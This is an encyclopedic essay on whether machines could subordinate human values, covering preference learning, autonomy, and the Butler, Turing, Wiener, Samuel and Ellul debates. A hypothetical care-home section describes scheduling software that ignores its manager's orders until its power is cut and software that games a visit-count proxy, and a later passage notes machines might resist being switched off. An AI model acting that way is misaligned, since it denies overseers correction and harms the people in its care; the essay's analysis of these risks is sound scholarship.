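# Can advanced machines subordinate human values? The arguments, the evidence and the part value alignment plays

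## What it would mean for machines to subordinate human values

Writers who warn that machines could subordinate human values mean that automation and artificial intelligence (AI) may reduce the influence of people's values on what happens in the world. The English writer Samuel Butler expressed an early version of this worry in 1863. Today it mostly concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and AI assistants, which people consult about their work and their lives. The remedy that AI researchers most often propose is value alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit human values. Several quite different things could go wrong, and how much value alignment could help depends on the problem.

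In a hypothetical care home with forty residents, the manager buys software that decides which carer visits which room, when, and for how long. The residents have values that bear on these decisions, such as friendship, privacy and being treated as adults. The software receives a record of choices, but almost no direct information about those values.

### Values and preferences

A value is a principle that a person uses to judge what matters across situations. A preference is narrower and ranks one option over another. A resident who values friendship may still prefer television to a visitor on a day when her hip hurts. Software that generalises from that day will send her fewer visitors. Economists learn about preferences by asking people what they want (stated preferences) or by watching what they choose (revealed preferences).

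Much of AI practice works with preferences rather than values because computers can use preferences more readily. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the preferentist approach. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people compare answers and the training pushes the model toward the kind they pick. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory in economics, and objects that current methods treat preferences as uniform and fixed.

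Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so the same value can produce opposite preferences when circumstances change. Some values are also hard to measure on a common scale. A resident may have no set trade-off between privacy and safety until she has to decide whether to leave her door unlocked, but scoring every outcome with a single number presupposes that she always had one.

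A system that infers people's values from their choices also needs an assumption about how people err, which the choices alone cannot supply. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability that a person picks option c proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from c and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always picks the best option. A learning system uses the formula in reverse to infer U from observed choices. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a system with a built-in bias toward simpler explanations cannot distinguish a person who pursues her preferences from one who perversely acts against them, if both make the same choices.

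Choices are still evidence of what people want, and sometimes better evidence than their words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI either by writing them down or by making choices from which it could infer them. The choices worked better, apparently because people found it hard to put their preferences into text. So the resident's own description of what she wants isn't necessarily more accurate than her behaviour. The experiment only compared ways of conveying preferences, though, so it doesn't show that either method conveys a person's values.

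In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have practical advantages, since a machine can observe them and economists have studied them extensively, but he doubts that they carry any authority over what a machine ought to do. They also reflect only the choices people actually face. If a care home has never offered an unhurried hour with the same carer every day, its residents' past choices can't show that they would want one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (people have lowered their wants to fit what they can get).

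A defender of preferences can appeal instead to informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. This is an improvement, but it is also a large concession, because someone must judge which facts are relevant, and a person's choices alone cannot settle that.

### Autonomy and agency

Suppose two addicts take the same drug at the same hour, but one hates his craving and wishes he were free of it, while the other doesn't mind his. Their revealed preferences are identical, yet most people would say that only the first is acting against himself.

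The American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin built an account of autonomy on this difference in the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes it as a hierarchy. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves us to act. We act autonomously when a second-order volition endorses the desire we act on. Frankfurt called a being without such volitions a wanton. Course notes from Pomona College quote him as saying that a wanton can have conflicting desires but has no preference about which of them wins. A system that learns only from its users' choices in effect treats them as wantons, because it ignores which desires they want to act on.

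Many readers dislike the account's implication that the contented addict is autonomous. The account also faces two standard objections. The first is that a hypnotist could implant the endorsement along with the desire. The second is that if endorsement makes a desire mine, something must make the endorsement mine too, which seems to require a third-order endorsement, and so on. Frankfurt answered that the regress stops at a wholehearted commitment, one the person sees no reason to deliberate about further. This does little to answer the first objection, because the hypnotist's subjects may be wholehearted.

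According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Dworkin first addressed manipulation by holding that a person lacks autonomy if others have influenced her identification with her motives so decisively that it no longer counts as her own choice. He later required instead that a person be able to change her preferences on reflection and act on them. The philosopher John Christman went further and made the history of a desire part of the test. That history matters a great deal when machines may shape what people want, because a survey of present attitudes cannot show how they arose.

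Feminist philosophers raised a harder case for Frankfurt's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who wears the clothes her husband likes, moves cities for his job, and tends not to form interests of her own. Because she is not torn about any of this, she seems autonomous on Frankfurt's account, which many feminists think is the wrong result. Relational theories of autonomy add social conditions. In causal versions, relationships and institutions help or hinder the development of a capacity that still belongs to the individual. In constitutive versions, certain conditions are part of what autonomy is, so a person without real options or real power over her life lacks autonomy however sincerely she endorses that life.

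The causal claim is hard to deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains a problem with the constitutive claim. If nobody can autonomously choose a life under another's authority, "autonomous" begins to mean "living in a way the theorist approves of". Uma Narayan, writing about women who veil, has a similar concern. She prefers an undemanding standard of autonomy because a demanding one makes it easy for the state to overrule people for their own good.

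Autonomy can be defined as governing one's life by values one would endorse on reflection, without manipulation or coercion. But the phrase "would endorse" is open to abuse, because a designer could imagine a wiser and calmer version of the person, attribute almost any view to her, and call the result autonomy.

Agency differs from autonomy. It is the capacity to set aims and act on them effectively. Groups can have it as well as individuals, so a residents' council that can change the meal times has more agency than one that can only send letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) distinguishes the two by noting that anyone who acts is an agent, even if forces she would reject control what she does. A resident who orders taxis and goes wherever she likes has plenty of agency, but her autonomy is doubtful if she goes to the casino because a persuasive advertising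 program gave her a taste for it. Her neighbour, who knows exactly what he values but cannot get anyone to act on it, has little agency and, a constitutive theorist would say, little autonomy either.

Engineers cause confusion here by using "autonomy" in a different sense. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) divides agency into seven capacities, including representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, planning and learning. The seventh, autonomy, is the capacity to exercise the other six without outside control. By that measure a robot vacuum cleaner has a little autonomy, even though it has no values to endorse.

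### Four ways to subordinate values, in one care home

One night, the manager's scheduling software leaves the dementia corridor without a carer. She orders it to stop, but it rejects her changes and keeps sending staff elsewhere until a technician cuts the power in the morning. This is *override*: a machine pursues an aim that conflicts with human values, and people cannot stop it in time. The machine need not hate anyone or want anything in a human sense. The definition includes "in time" because stopping the software in the morning does not help a resident who fell during the night.

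Now suppose the software stops whenever the manager tells it to. Its designers wanted good care but could not measure it, so they had the software maximise logged visits instead. A carer logs a visit by tapping a badge at the door. Ten two-minute visits count for more than one twenty-minute conversation, so the software fills the rota with two-minute visits. This is *proxy substitution*, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for a value instead of the value itself. The manager can intervene but may see no reason to, because her dashboard shows more logged visits than in any previous month.

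Even if the measure is repaired so that the visits are long and kind, the company that sells the software still sets its rules for two hundred homes at once. A night nurse knows that one man sleeps badly if anyone wakes him before eight, but she has no way to enter this in the software. The residents' council votes for later suppers and nothing changes. Everyone in the building holds the same values as before, but those values no longer shape how the place runs. This *loss of influence* can happen even when the software works correctly and follows every instruction.

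The remaining case is *value change*, in which people's values shift because of the machines they use. After a year of brief visits and long evenings with a talking tablet, the residents say in the annual survey that they would like less company, and the software gives them less. The home now does well by every measure of preference.

It is also the hardest of the four to judge, because people's values change often, and often for the better. One resident may have discovered that she likes to read alone. Another may have stopped wanting company because she could not have it, like the fox in the political theorist Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences, who decides he does not want the grapes he cannot reach. Elster thought the fox's change happened unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting what he could not have. Both residents send the carer away, so their recorded choices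 look the same. Bringing company back for a month might reveal the difference, since the second resident could come to want it again and the first would not. One could also explain to each woman how her preference came about and ask whether she still stands by it. Neither test is conclusive, and some philosophers, including Marilyn Friedman, hold that even a preference formed under bad conditions can be autonomous if the person has reflected on it and rejected the alternatives.

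One of these cases can lead to another, as when two-minute visits teach people to expect nothing from a visit. Each case still needs its own evidence and its own remedy. A reliable off switch addresses override but does not stop the badge-tapping. A better measure of care does not give the night nurse a say, and giving residents a vote settles little if the software has already changed what they will vote for.

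### What value alignment covers

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, state the value alignment problem as the question of how to keep the activities and goals of autonomous systems in line with human values. They use "value" more narrowly than the care home requires, for judgements about what one morally ought to do. Their list of difficulties brings out the two halves of the task. Whether anyone can encode or teach values in their full complexity is a technical matter. Who may legitimately choose the values, which ones to include, and what to do when they change over time are mostly normative matters, and no gain in engineering skill answers them. van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible and that designers should aim to make the remaining failures limited, justified and open to revision.

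Intent alignment is the more modest aim of making a system try to do what its user or operator wants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists intentions as one proposed target of alignment, alongside instructions, interests and values. In the care home, software that pursues badge taps fails at intent alignment if the manager wants good care. But if she wants badge taps because inspectors count them, the same software is aligned with her intent, and the residents are no better off. Software that does what its vendor wants can likewise deny everyone else a say in the rules. Intent alignment bears most directly on override, and even there it protects only the people whose intentions the system follows.

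Full value alignment goes further, at least in theory, because a system aligned with the residents' values would presumably leave them a say if they value having one. But alignment is a property of the software, and it probably cannot ensure this when the vendor's contract determines who may change the rules.

### Work, tools and delegation

Whether people keep their jobs is a separate question from whether human values govern, though losing a job can be a disaster. A care home could keep every carer on full pay while software makes every decision. It could also replace half its carers and let a strong residents' council direct the machines. Work is still relevant because it gives people leverage and experience as well as wages. Carers who can refuse a shift or resign have some leverage over how the home treats its residents. Those who plan their own rounds for years also learn to notice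 when a quiet man is quieter than usual. Automation can remove that leverage, or the chance to learn, even if the carers keep their jobs.

One could fairly object that tools usually extend what people can do, and that there is no obvious reason to presume the opposite of software. A scheduler that saves each carer an hour of paperwork gives forty residents more company. Van Lier and colleagues, though cautious, expect that robots could open ordinary activities to more people and let them live more independently. Chai and Railton illustrate the basic bargain with a driverless taxi. The passenger names the destination and leaves the turns to the car, so she gives up control of the means but still chooses the end. The service would be useless if she had to specify every turn.

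Handing over a decision can itself be an exercise of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy observes that a person who follows someone else's advice still relies on her own judgement that she should follow it. A resident who lets the software run her diary because she would rather spend her mornings painting is governing her life by her own values. Some critics think that severe constraint destroys autonomy even when a person entered it freely. They would ask what happens later, when she wants to see a friend at ten but the software has scheduled physiotherapy. That seems the right question, because her consent in January does not obviously cover rules that the vendor changes in June.

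People also make mistakes when they delegate. In the experiment that compared written preferences with choices, many participants did not recognise which method served them better and chose the less accurate agent to decide for them. Such a mistake is not a loss of autonomy as long as people can discover it and take back control of the decision.

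## 1863 to 1964: whether a machine can work against its maker's purposes

### Butler's argument from usefulness

The worry that people might be unable to take back control from their machines goes back at least to 1863. That year, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution to engines and clocks. He argued that usefulness to people determines which machines get copied, much as the struggle to survive determines which variants leave descendants in nature. People copy the device that serves them better and stop making its rival, as watches might one day replace clocks. Butler held that this selection works faster than natural selection.

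This process doesn't require machines to want anything or anyone to decide where it should lead. Each improvement benefits the person who makes it, but it also adds to the machines' "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler thought would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. Meanwhile more and more men spend their lives tending machinery. He expected people to end up like horses and dogs. The machines would treat them kindly, since they would still need people to fuel them, mend them and build their successors, but people would no longer be in charge. His remedy was to destroy every machine immediately. He said that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

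Nine years later, in *Erewhon*, a novel that grew out of the letter, Butler gave the argument to a professor whose treatise persuades his countrymen to destroy most of their machinery. The professor stresses that machines go from servants to masters by steps too small to notice, until people would suffer badly if they stopped looking after them. Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs, so that a man digging with a spade has a longer arm.

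If people keep only the machines that serve them, one would expect obedient machines, just as breeders who kept only useful dogs got obedient dogs. Butler's comparison with horses therefore seems backwards, because people are still doing the selecting. Dependence doesn't reverse the relation either, since people depend on wheat without being governed by it. But his test does identify a real problem, because a society that cannot give up a machine has to accept whatever conditions come with it, and that could reduce people's influence even if the machine has no aims. Butler did not try to answer whether those conditions would conflict with what people value.

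Butler also disowned the theory. Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought he was mocking Darwin, so in May 1872 Butler wrote to Darwin to explain. He called the idea that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He wanted the novel to show how a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible, and his real target was a work of theology, Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*. His argument may be better than he thought, but it would be wrong to cite him as someone who foresaw the danger and tried to warn the world.

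### Turing's power switch

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, took up Butler's conclusion in two BBC radio talks. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He reasoned that they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage people should therefore expect "the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

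On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast Turing's talk *Can digital computers think?* He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species would still feel greatly humbled. He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

Turing gave reasons to expect machines to become cleverer than people, but no reason to expect that cleverer machines would take over. A tutor may be much cleverer than the family that employs him and still teach what they ask. It is also unclear how far Turing meant the remark as a warning. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads both talks as satire with a serious purpose. He argues that Turing was mocking intellectuals who used their standing to hold on to power, and that he hoped learning machines, taught by individuals rather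 than by corporations or states, would spread power more widely. If so, Turing partly welcomed the prospect that frightened some of his listeners.

The power switch deserves more attention than Turing gave it. He took for granted that people would know when the strategic moments had come.

### Wiener's case against the off switch

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common, reassuring belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does.

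His evidence began with a checkers program that the engineer Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. A simple program of this type gives every legal move a score, such as

score = a × command of the board + b × mobility + c × number of pieces,

and plays the move with the highest score. If the weights a, b and c never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it for ever. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. It adjusts the weights so that high scores go to the positions that mostly occurred in games it won. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book of 1964, used the figures 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 to illustrate two possible weightings. The second gives command of the board more importance relative to the other two factors, and the program would play differently as a result.

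Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who wrote them. He concluded that they had escaped from "completely effective control". Samuel still had some control, because he could switch the computer off and had chosen the list of factors himself. The programs were also clumsy in the endgame. But the programmer could no longer foresee the program's moves well enough to defeat it.

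Wiener granted that people may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build, but argued that they may need longer to understand it than the machine needs to finish its task. The machine doesn't have to be more intelligent than they are, only faster at what it does. For example, a car may hit a wall before its driver has seen the danger and reacted.

Speed matters because human control works by feedback. People act, observe the result, and correct what they are doing. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, an operator can have a working switch and not know when to use it.

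One can write the condition as an inequality. People can prevent a harm only if

d + u + a < h,

where d is the time before news of the problem reaches them, u the time they need to understand it, a the time they need to act, and h the time before the harm becomes irreversible. Turing's power switch makes a very small, but it does nothing about d or u.

Wiener's example of a bottle factory shows that a machine need not be fast to cause harm. The owner has the factory programmed for maximum productivity, and it makes so many bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped it on any day of those six months, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener therefore held that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different timescales, whichever is faster. He applied this to science too. Fifty years of science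 are like a day in one person's life, so an individual scientist sees too little of the process to judge reliably whether it serves the ends he cares about.

People can build safety devices that react faster than they do. A fuse cuts the current before anyone smells smoke, and a stock alarm could have saved the bottle factory. Such devices work well when designers know in advance what harm looks like. But designers have to define harm for the alarm, and if they have overlooked something that matters to them, the alarm probably won't protect it.

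### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener's war game shows how much harm such an oversight could do. He thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. The programmers would have to use a simulated war with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine could choose a policy that won on points but destroyed the country.

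Wiener found the same pattern in folk tales and ghost stories. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and soon afterwards an official from his son's factory brings him exactly that sum as consolation for his son's death in the machinery. Wiener concluded that people must make sure that what they ask of a machine is "the purpose which we really desire", rather than a "colorful imitation" of it.

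Wiener asked for certainty about the purpose when people use a machine that they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, but writers who quote this line often leave out that condition. A badly stated purpose does limited harm if people notice and correct it early, and a machine they cannot stop is tolerable if its purpose is right. People can therefore prevent disaster by keeping the machine correctable or by getting the purpose right. Later researchers tried the second approach by having machines learn the purpose from people instead of taking it from a written instruction.

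Wiener also made a more ambitious claim by comparing machines to slaves. He said that slavery is wrong because it is cruel, but that it is also self-contradictory. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. Wiener reasoned that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. He thought that as machines become more capable, the machine dominance Butler had described comes nearer.

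This argument is much weaker than the one about feedback. A Greek philosopher had a life and purposes of his own before anyone enslaved him, which is why his obedience was never complete. Wiener gives no reason to think that a checkers program has anything comparable. The analogy is better at showing how a master can lose influence than at showing that his servant has turned against him. A master who cannot follow his secretary's accounts may end up approving whatever the secretary proposes, even if the secretary is loyal, and people could come to depend on a machine's conclusions in the same way.

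### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of the reply. He argued that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

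Samuel's slogan about what goes in and what comes out can mean that every output follows from the program and the data it receives. That was true of his checkers program, although some of the data came from its opponents rather than from Samuel. The slogan can also mean that the programmer foresaw every output, which was false. Wiener pointed out in 1964 that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no difficulty in beating it. The reassurance that Wiener attacked needs the second meaning, because a programmer who knows only that the outputs follow from his rules does not yet know when to step in.

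Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions is a bigger problem for his case. If a war game awards a hundred points for destroying an enemy base and deducts ten for losing one of the player's own cities, a program that maximises points will give up cities to destroy bases. Its programmer never wanted that, but it follows by his rules from the aim he specified, so it is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense. The program does this without having a will and without malfunctioning. Samuel's account of how machines work therefore allows the disaster Wiener described, although Samuel meant to refute him.

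He could correctly reply that the mistake is then the programmer's, which matters for deciding whom to blame and whose work to improve. But Wiener had also located the fault in the instructions. His monkey's paw has no will of its own that affects the story. Wiener did invite the misunderstanding by adding the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. He listed this among tales of literal-minded magic, but the genie's vow is malicious, and more careful wording would not have removed the malice.

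Samuel has the stronger argument on whether machines can have aims of their own. A system pursues final aims for their own sake and subsidiary aims as means to them. The checkers program changed how it tried to win, but winning remained its final aim. By Wiener's own definition, a system learns if it adjusts how it turns inputs into outputs so as to perform better by some criterion of merit. The adjustment takes the criterion as given, so this kind of learning does not produce a new final aim. Later writers argued that a machine might still resist correction, because being switched off would interfere with almost any aim that people had given it. Wiener did not make that argument, and without it his talk of a coming dominance of machines goes beyond what he showed.

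The statistician I. J. Good (1962) responded to the objection that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He answered that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might be able to feel after all. The first answer is enough for most practical purposes, since a missile is just as dangerous without a will. But it doesn't settle the dispute in Wiener's favour, because a homing missile pursues a target that someone else picked, which is what Samuel said machines do.

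### Samuel's later verdict

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and expected it to reduce technological unemployment. In March 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, admitting that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review. Samuel (1981) praised the earlier paper as level-headed but saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in the *Science* article. He thought that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, and that people who shared them were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

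Two decades of mostly useful computing count against part of what Wiener wrote. He had said that disastrous results "are to be expected" wherever people and an agency foreign to them work together without a complete understanding of the purpose. Throughout those years people gave computers incomplete instructions, and the result was usually a nuisance that somebody fixed. But this record is weaker evidence about his central case, a machine that acts too quickly and irreversibly for anyone to correct the mistake. Most computers of the period did not act that way, and a single failure in one that did could outweigh many successes.

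The earlier paper also makes Wiener and Samuel look closer in their views than Samuel's tone suggests. According to the passage that Samuel quoted, Wiener thought in 1952 that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not through any independent will. A factory that bankrupts its owner by following his instructions fits that description. Samuel endorsed Wiener's conclusion in 1981, although he said that Wiener's calm had rested on a belief that computers would always be far less complex than the brain, and that new chips had greatly narrowed the gap. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener again blamed people. He said there was definitely a danger that computers would get the upper hand, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

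### What *God and Golem, Inc.* added

In his 1964 book, Wiener put the dispute in religious terms. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom he made. Wiener asked whether any creator can play a real game against his own creature, and took Samuel's checkers program as evidence that a limited creator can. He reported that the program beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period, but that Samuel was no expert to begin with and could beat it again after some instruction and practice. This supports Wiener's claim that the program's skill was real and that its maker had not foreseen it. Samuel was able to catch up because losing at checkers did him no harm, whereas the owner of the bottle factory had no chance to try again.

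Butler had thought that machines would need people for as long as they could not reproduce. Elsewhere in the book, Wiener argued that machines could reproduce in principle. If one feeds random electrical noise into a machine, its output reveals how it would respond to any input, and another machine could use that record to assemble a working copy. He offered this only as proof that some method exists. Machines still needed people in practice, but Wiener's argument means that Butler's safeguard depends on the state of engineering and not on a law of nature.

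Wiener also wrote that a learning machine can take over any activity that has a clear-cut, objective test of success, or criterion of merit. Checkers has such a test, but the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland* does not. The hoops walk about and the Queen keeps changing the rules, so no player could learn a winning policy. War and business lie in between, since people can formalise them as games with definite rules. Wiener suspected that some people were already doing this to decide when to start a nuclear war.

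This helps to explain why anyone would put the wrong purpose into a machine. Even a careful and intelligent general staff could do so in the war game. They want their country to survive as a place worth living in, but a learning machine cannot use that as a test, so they use points instead. Anyone who wants such a machine to run a school or a hospital must likewise decide what counts as winning before the machine can learn anything.

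## From 1954: the claim that technology reshapes human ends to fit its means

Several writers on technology argued that human values can lose their influence on the world even if nobody builds a machine that has a goal. People adopt efficient means, rearrange their lives so that the means work well, and gradually come to want whatever those means can deliver. In this way, people may lose even the knowledge of what they want, which the general staff in Wiener's war game had before they settled for points.

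### Ellul and the one best way

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the most sweeping version of the argument in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean any method that people work out rationally and judge by its efficiency. Power looms, double-entry bookkeeping and propaganda are all examples. He thought earlier societies had kept technique within limits. Swiss soldiers of the sixteenth century carried great swords in at least nine shapes, because smiths and owners cared about beauty and display. When a New England family called its neighbours to a "bee", the shared work was mostly an excuse to get together.

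Ellul argued that people in modern societies adopt the most efficient method automatically. Once they have measured the results of two methods, he thought, they can no more choose between them than they can choose whether 4 is greater than 3. A person who adopts the better method merely records a result, which a machine could do equally well. Anyone who prefers a traditional or moral way of doing things has to compete with people who don't, and will lose. People now use the same reasoning to argue that competition forces firms to adopt AI.

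Ellul also argued that each technique makes others necessary, and nobody in his two examples chose where the chain would lead. The flying shuttle of 1733 created a need for more yarn, which the spinning jenny met. The jenny then produced more yarn than weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright built his power loom. Owners grouped looms together to share an engine, and the resulting factories needed finance, transport and workers. The workers crowded into cities, which needed planning and mass entertainment. Coordinating all this took a stronger state, which needed propaganda to make people cooperate willingly. Ellul's household example is the kitchen waste-disposal unit, which saves housework but pollutes rivers, so engineers must then find a way to put oxygen back into the water.

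Ellul therefore rejected the common view that technology is neutral and everything depends on how people use it. He considered running over one's neighbours with a car a crime, not a use of the car. He worried about the effects technology has when people use it as its makers intended.

The comparison with arithmetic is the weak point of the argument. Numbers have a single order, but a method is efficient only relative to a particular result and the drawbacks being counted. The bee was probably a poor way to get work done but a good way to see one's friends. People have to decide which result matters before they can pick the most efficient method. Ellul could answer that modern people always choose output, and that this is his complaint. But then they are choosing methods on the basis of a value judgement, which they could change.

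Ellul also makes his theory very hard to refute. He reports that capitalists buy the patents on better machines to keep them out of use. This looks like people overruling the most efficient method, but he counts it in his favour because he expects capitalism to perish for resisting technique. He also counts both the concentration of factories and their later dispersal as support, saying that companies that break up large plants have found a method that is more efficient from another point of view.

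### Winner's reverse adaptation

The American political theorist Langdon Winner made the idea more precise in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), where he used the term "reverse adaptation" for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". In the ordinary picture of tools, a person picks a tool for a purpose and judges the result by that original purpose. Winner thought this was true of a saw but rarely of a telephone network or an army. Most people deal with only one part of such a system, as employees or customers, and the system works only if many people behave in fixed ways. People who spend all day meeting standards of speed and output may then apply them to the rest of life. Winner's example is the speed-reading course, which treats reading as a way to absorb the most information per minute, although one reason to read slowly is to think.

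His account of the College Board, which runs entrance examinations for American colleges, shows how an end could change in stages. People want schools to educate children, which is a rich but vague aim. They also want to know how well the schools are doing, so they adopt a multiple-choice test that a computer can score. The test measures only what a student can show by filling in squares with a pencil for four hours. Students and teachers soon learn what it rewards, and Winner says it was not unusual for pupils in their last year to spend most of their time preparing for it. Skills the test leaves out begin to suffer, and by the 1970s people were worried about basic writing. Finally, the aim itself shifts. An official of the testing organisation said teachers were warning that schools would not value writing if the College Board did not require it.

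One could accept all of this except the last stage. Teachers might care about writing as much as ever but neglect it because their pupils' college places depend on the test. In that case the test has changed their incentives but not their values, and adding an essay to it might solve much of the problem. Winner's evidence that people behaved differently is much stronger than his evidence that they wanted different things.

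Winner found similar patterns in large organisations, which may dominate their markets, influence their regulators, stimulate demand for their products, announce crises that only they can solve, or look for a new mission when the old one ends. After NASA had landed men on the Moon, it proposed a space shuttle, trips to the planets and colonies on asteroids. According to Winner, the underlying argument was always that the country must not let the team fall apart. He writes as if "the system" feared extinction, but engineers, contractors and the cities that depended on them were the ones with something to fear. Described that way, the case looks like ordinary interest-group politics. It also has limits, since NASA got its shuttle but not its asteroid colonies.

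Winner was more cautious than Ellul. He did not claim that reverse adaptation is universal or even that it is always bad. He did not call the resulting needs false, since a man who says he must have an automatic garage door does feel the need, but he argued that such needs are not autonomous if a large organisation deliberately produced them. He granted that human needs have always depended on what a society offers, but thought that planned manipulation had become far greater than before, though he gave no measurements.

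### Weizenbaum on judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a related worry after watching people use his program ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by recognising patterns in what people typed and building replies from them. Weizenbaum (1966), in *A Computer Program for the Study of Natural Language Communication*, wrote that when someone explains such a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". ELIZA's users were harder to disillusion, and Korducki, writing for History.com, repeats the story that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his later conclusion that even very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking".

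The secretary's request for privacy is weak evidence of delusion, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and few of them think the diary understands. But ELIZA did show that people may accept a very poor substitute for a listener. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* says the lesson was that simulated intelligence was enough to convince people, even though only one side of the conversation understood anything.

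In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is a calculation that someone could eventually program, while choosing requires judgement, which can take account of emotions and other non-mathematical factors. He allowed that artificial intelligence might be possible, but held that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

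Suppose a parole board starts to use a formula that estimates each prisoner's risk of reoffending. The members used to ask whether a man had changed, whether he had suffered enough, and whether his victims would be safe. The formula addresses only the last question, though it may do so better than the board did, since members get tired and have prejudices. Weizenbaum's distinction between choice and calculation matters here because the members might eventually forget the other questions, and so stop considering mercy without having decided that it doesn't matter.

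### What Heidegger and Marcuse added

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger published his essay "The Question Concerning Technology" in the same year as Ellul's book. He thought that, before people choose anything, technology leads them to see the world as a stock of resources. Once the Rhine has a power station, people see the river as a source of water power, and even its scenery as something for the holiday industry to sell. People who see a river only in this way stop thinking of other ways to value it, without ever having decided against them.

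Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher who had studied with Heidegger, made the argument political. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that industrial society controls people largely through their own wants, so that they willingly defend the arrangements that confine them. He also thought that workers suffered from too little automation. Winner explains that Marcuse believed complete automation could end the servitude of people who work as instruments, but that managers were using the threat of it to extract more work. On this view, machines could take most of the jobs and leave people freer to live by their values.

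### Who chooses the technology

Emmanuel Mesthene, who directed a Harvard research programme on technology and society in the 1960s, gave the optimistic reply that technology creates new possibilities and leaves people to choose among them. He agreed that values change when people can pursue things that used to be impossible, but he saw this as a normal response to having more options.

Many inventions widen choice, but some new options remove old ones. When most people in a town own cars, shops move to the ring road and the bus company cuts its service. Someone who would rather not drive then has fewer options than before. Whether a technology widens choice overall therefore depends on the case, and often on the person.

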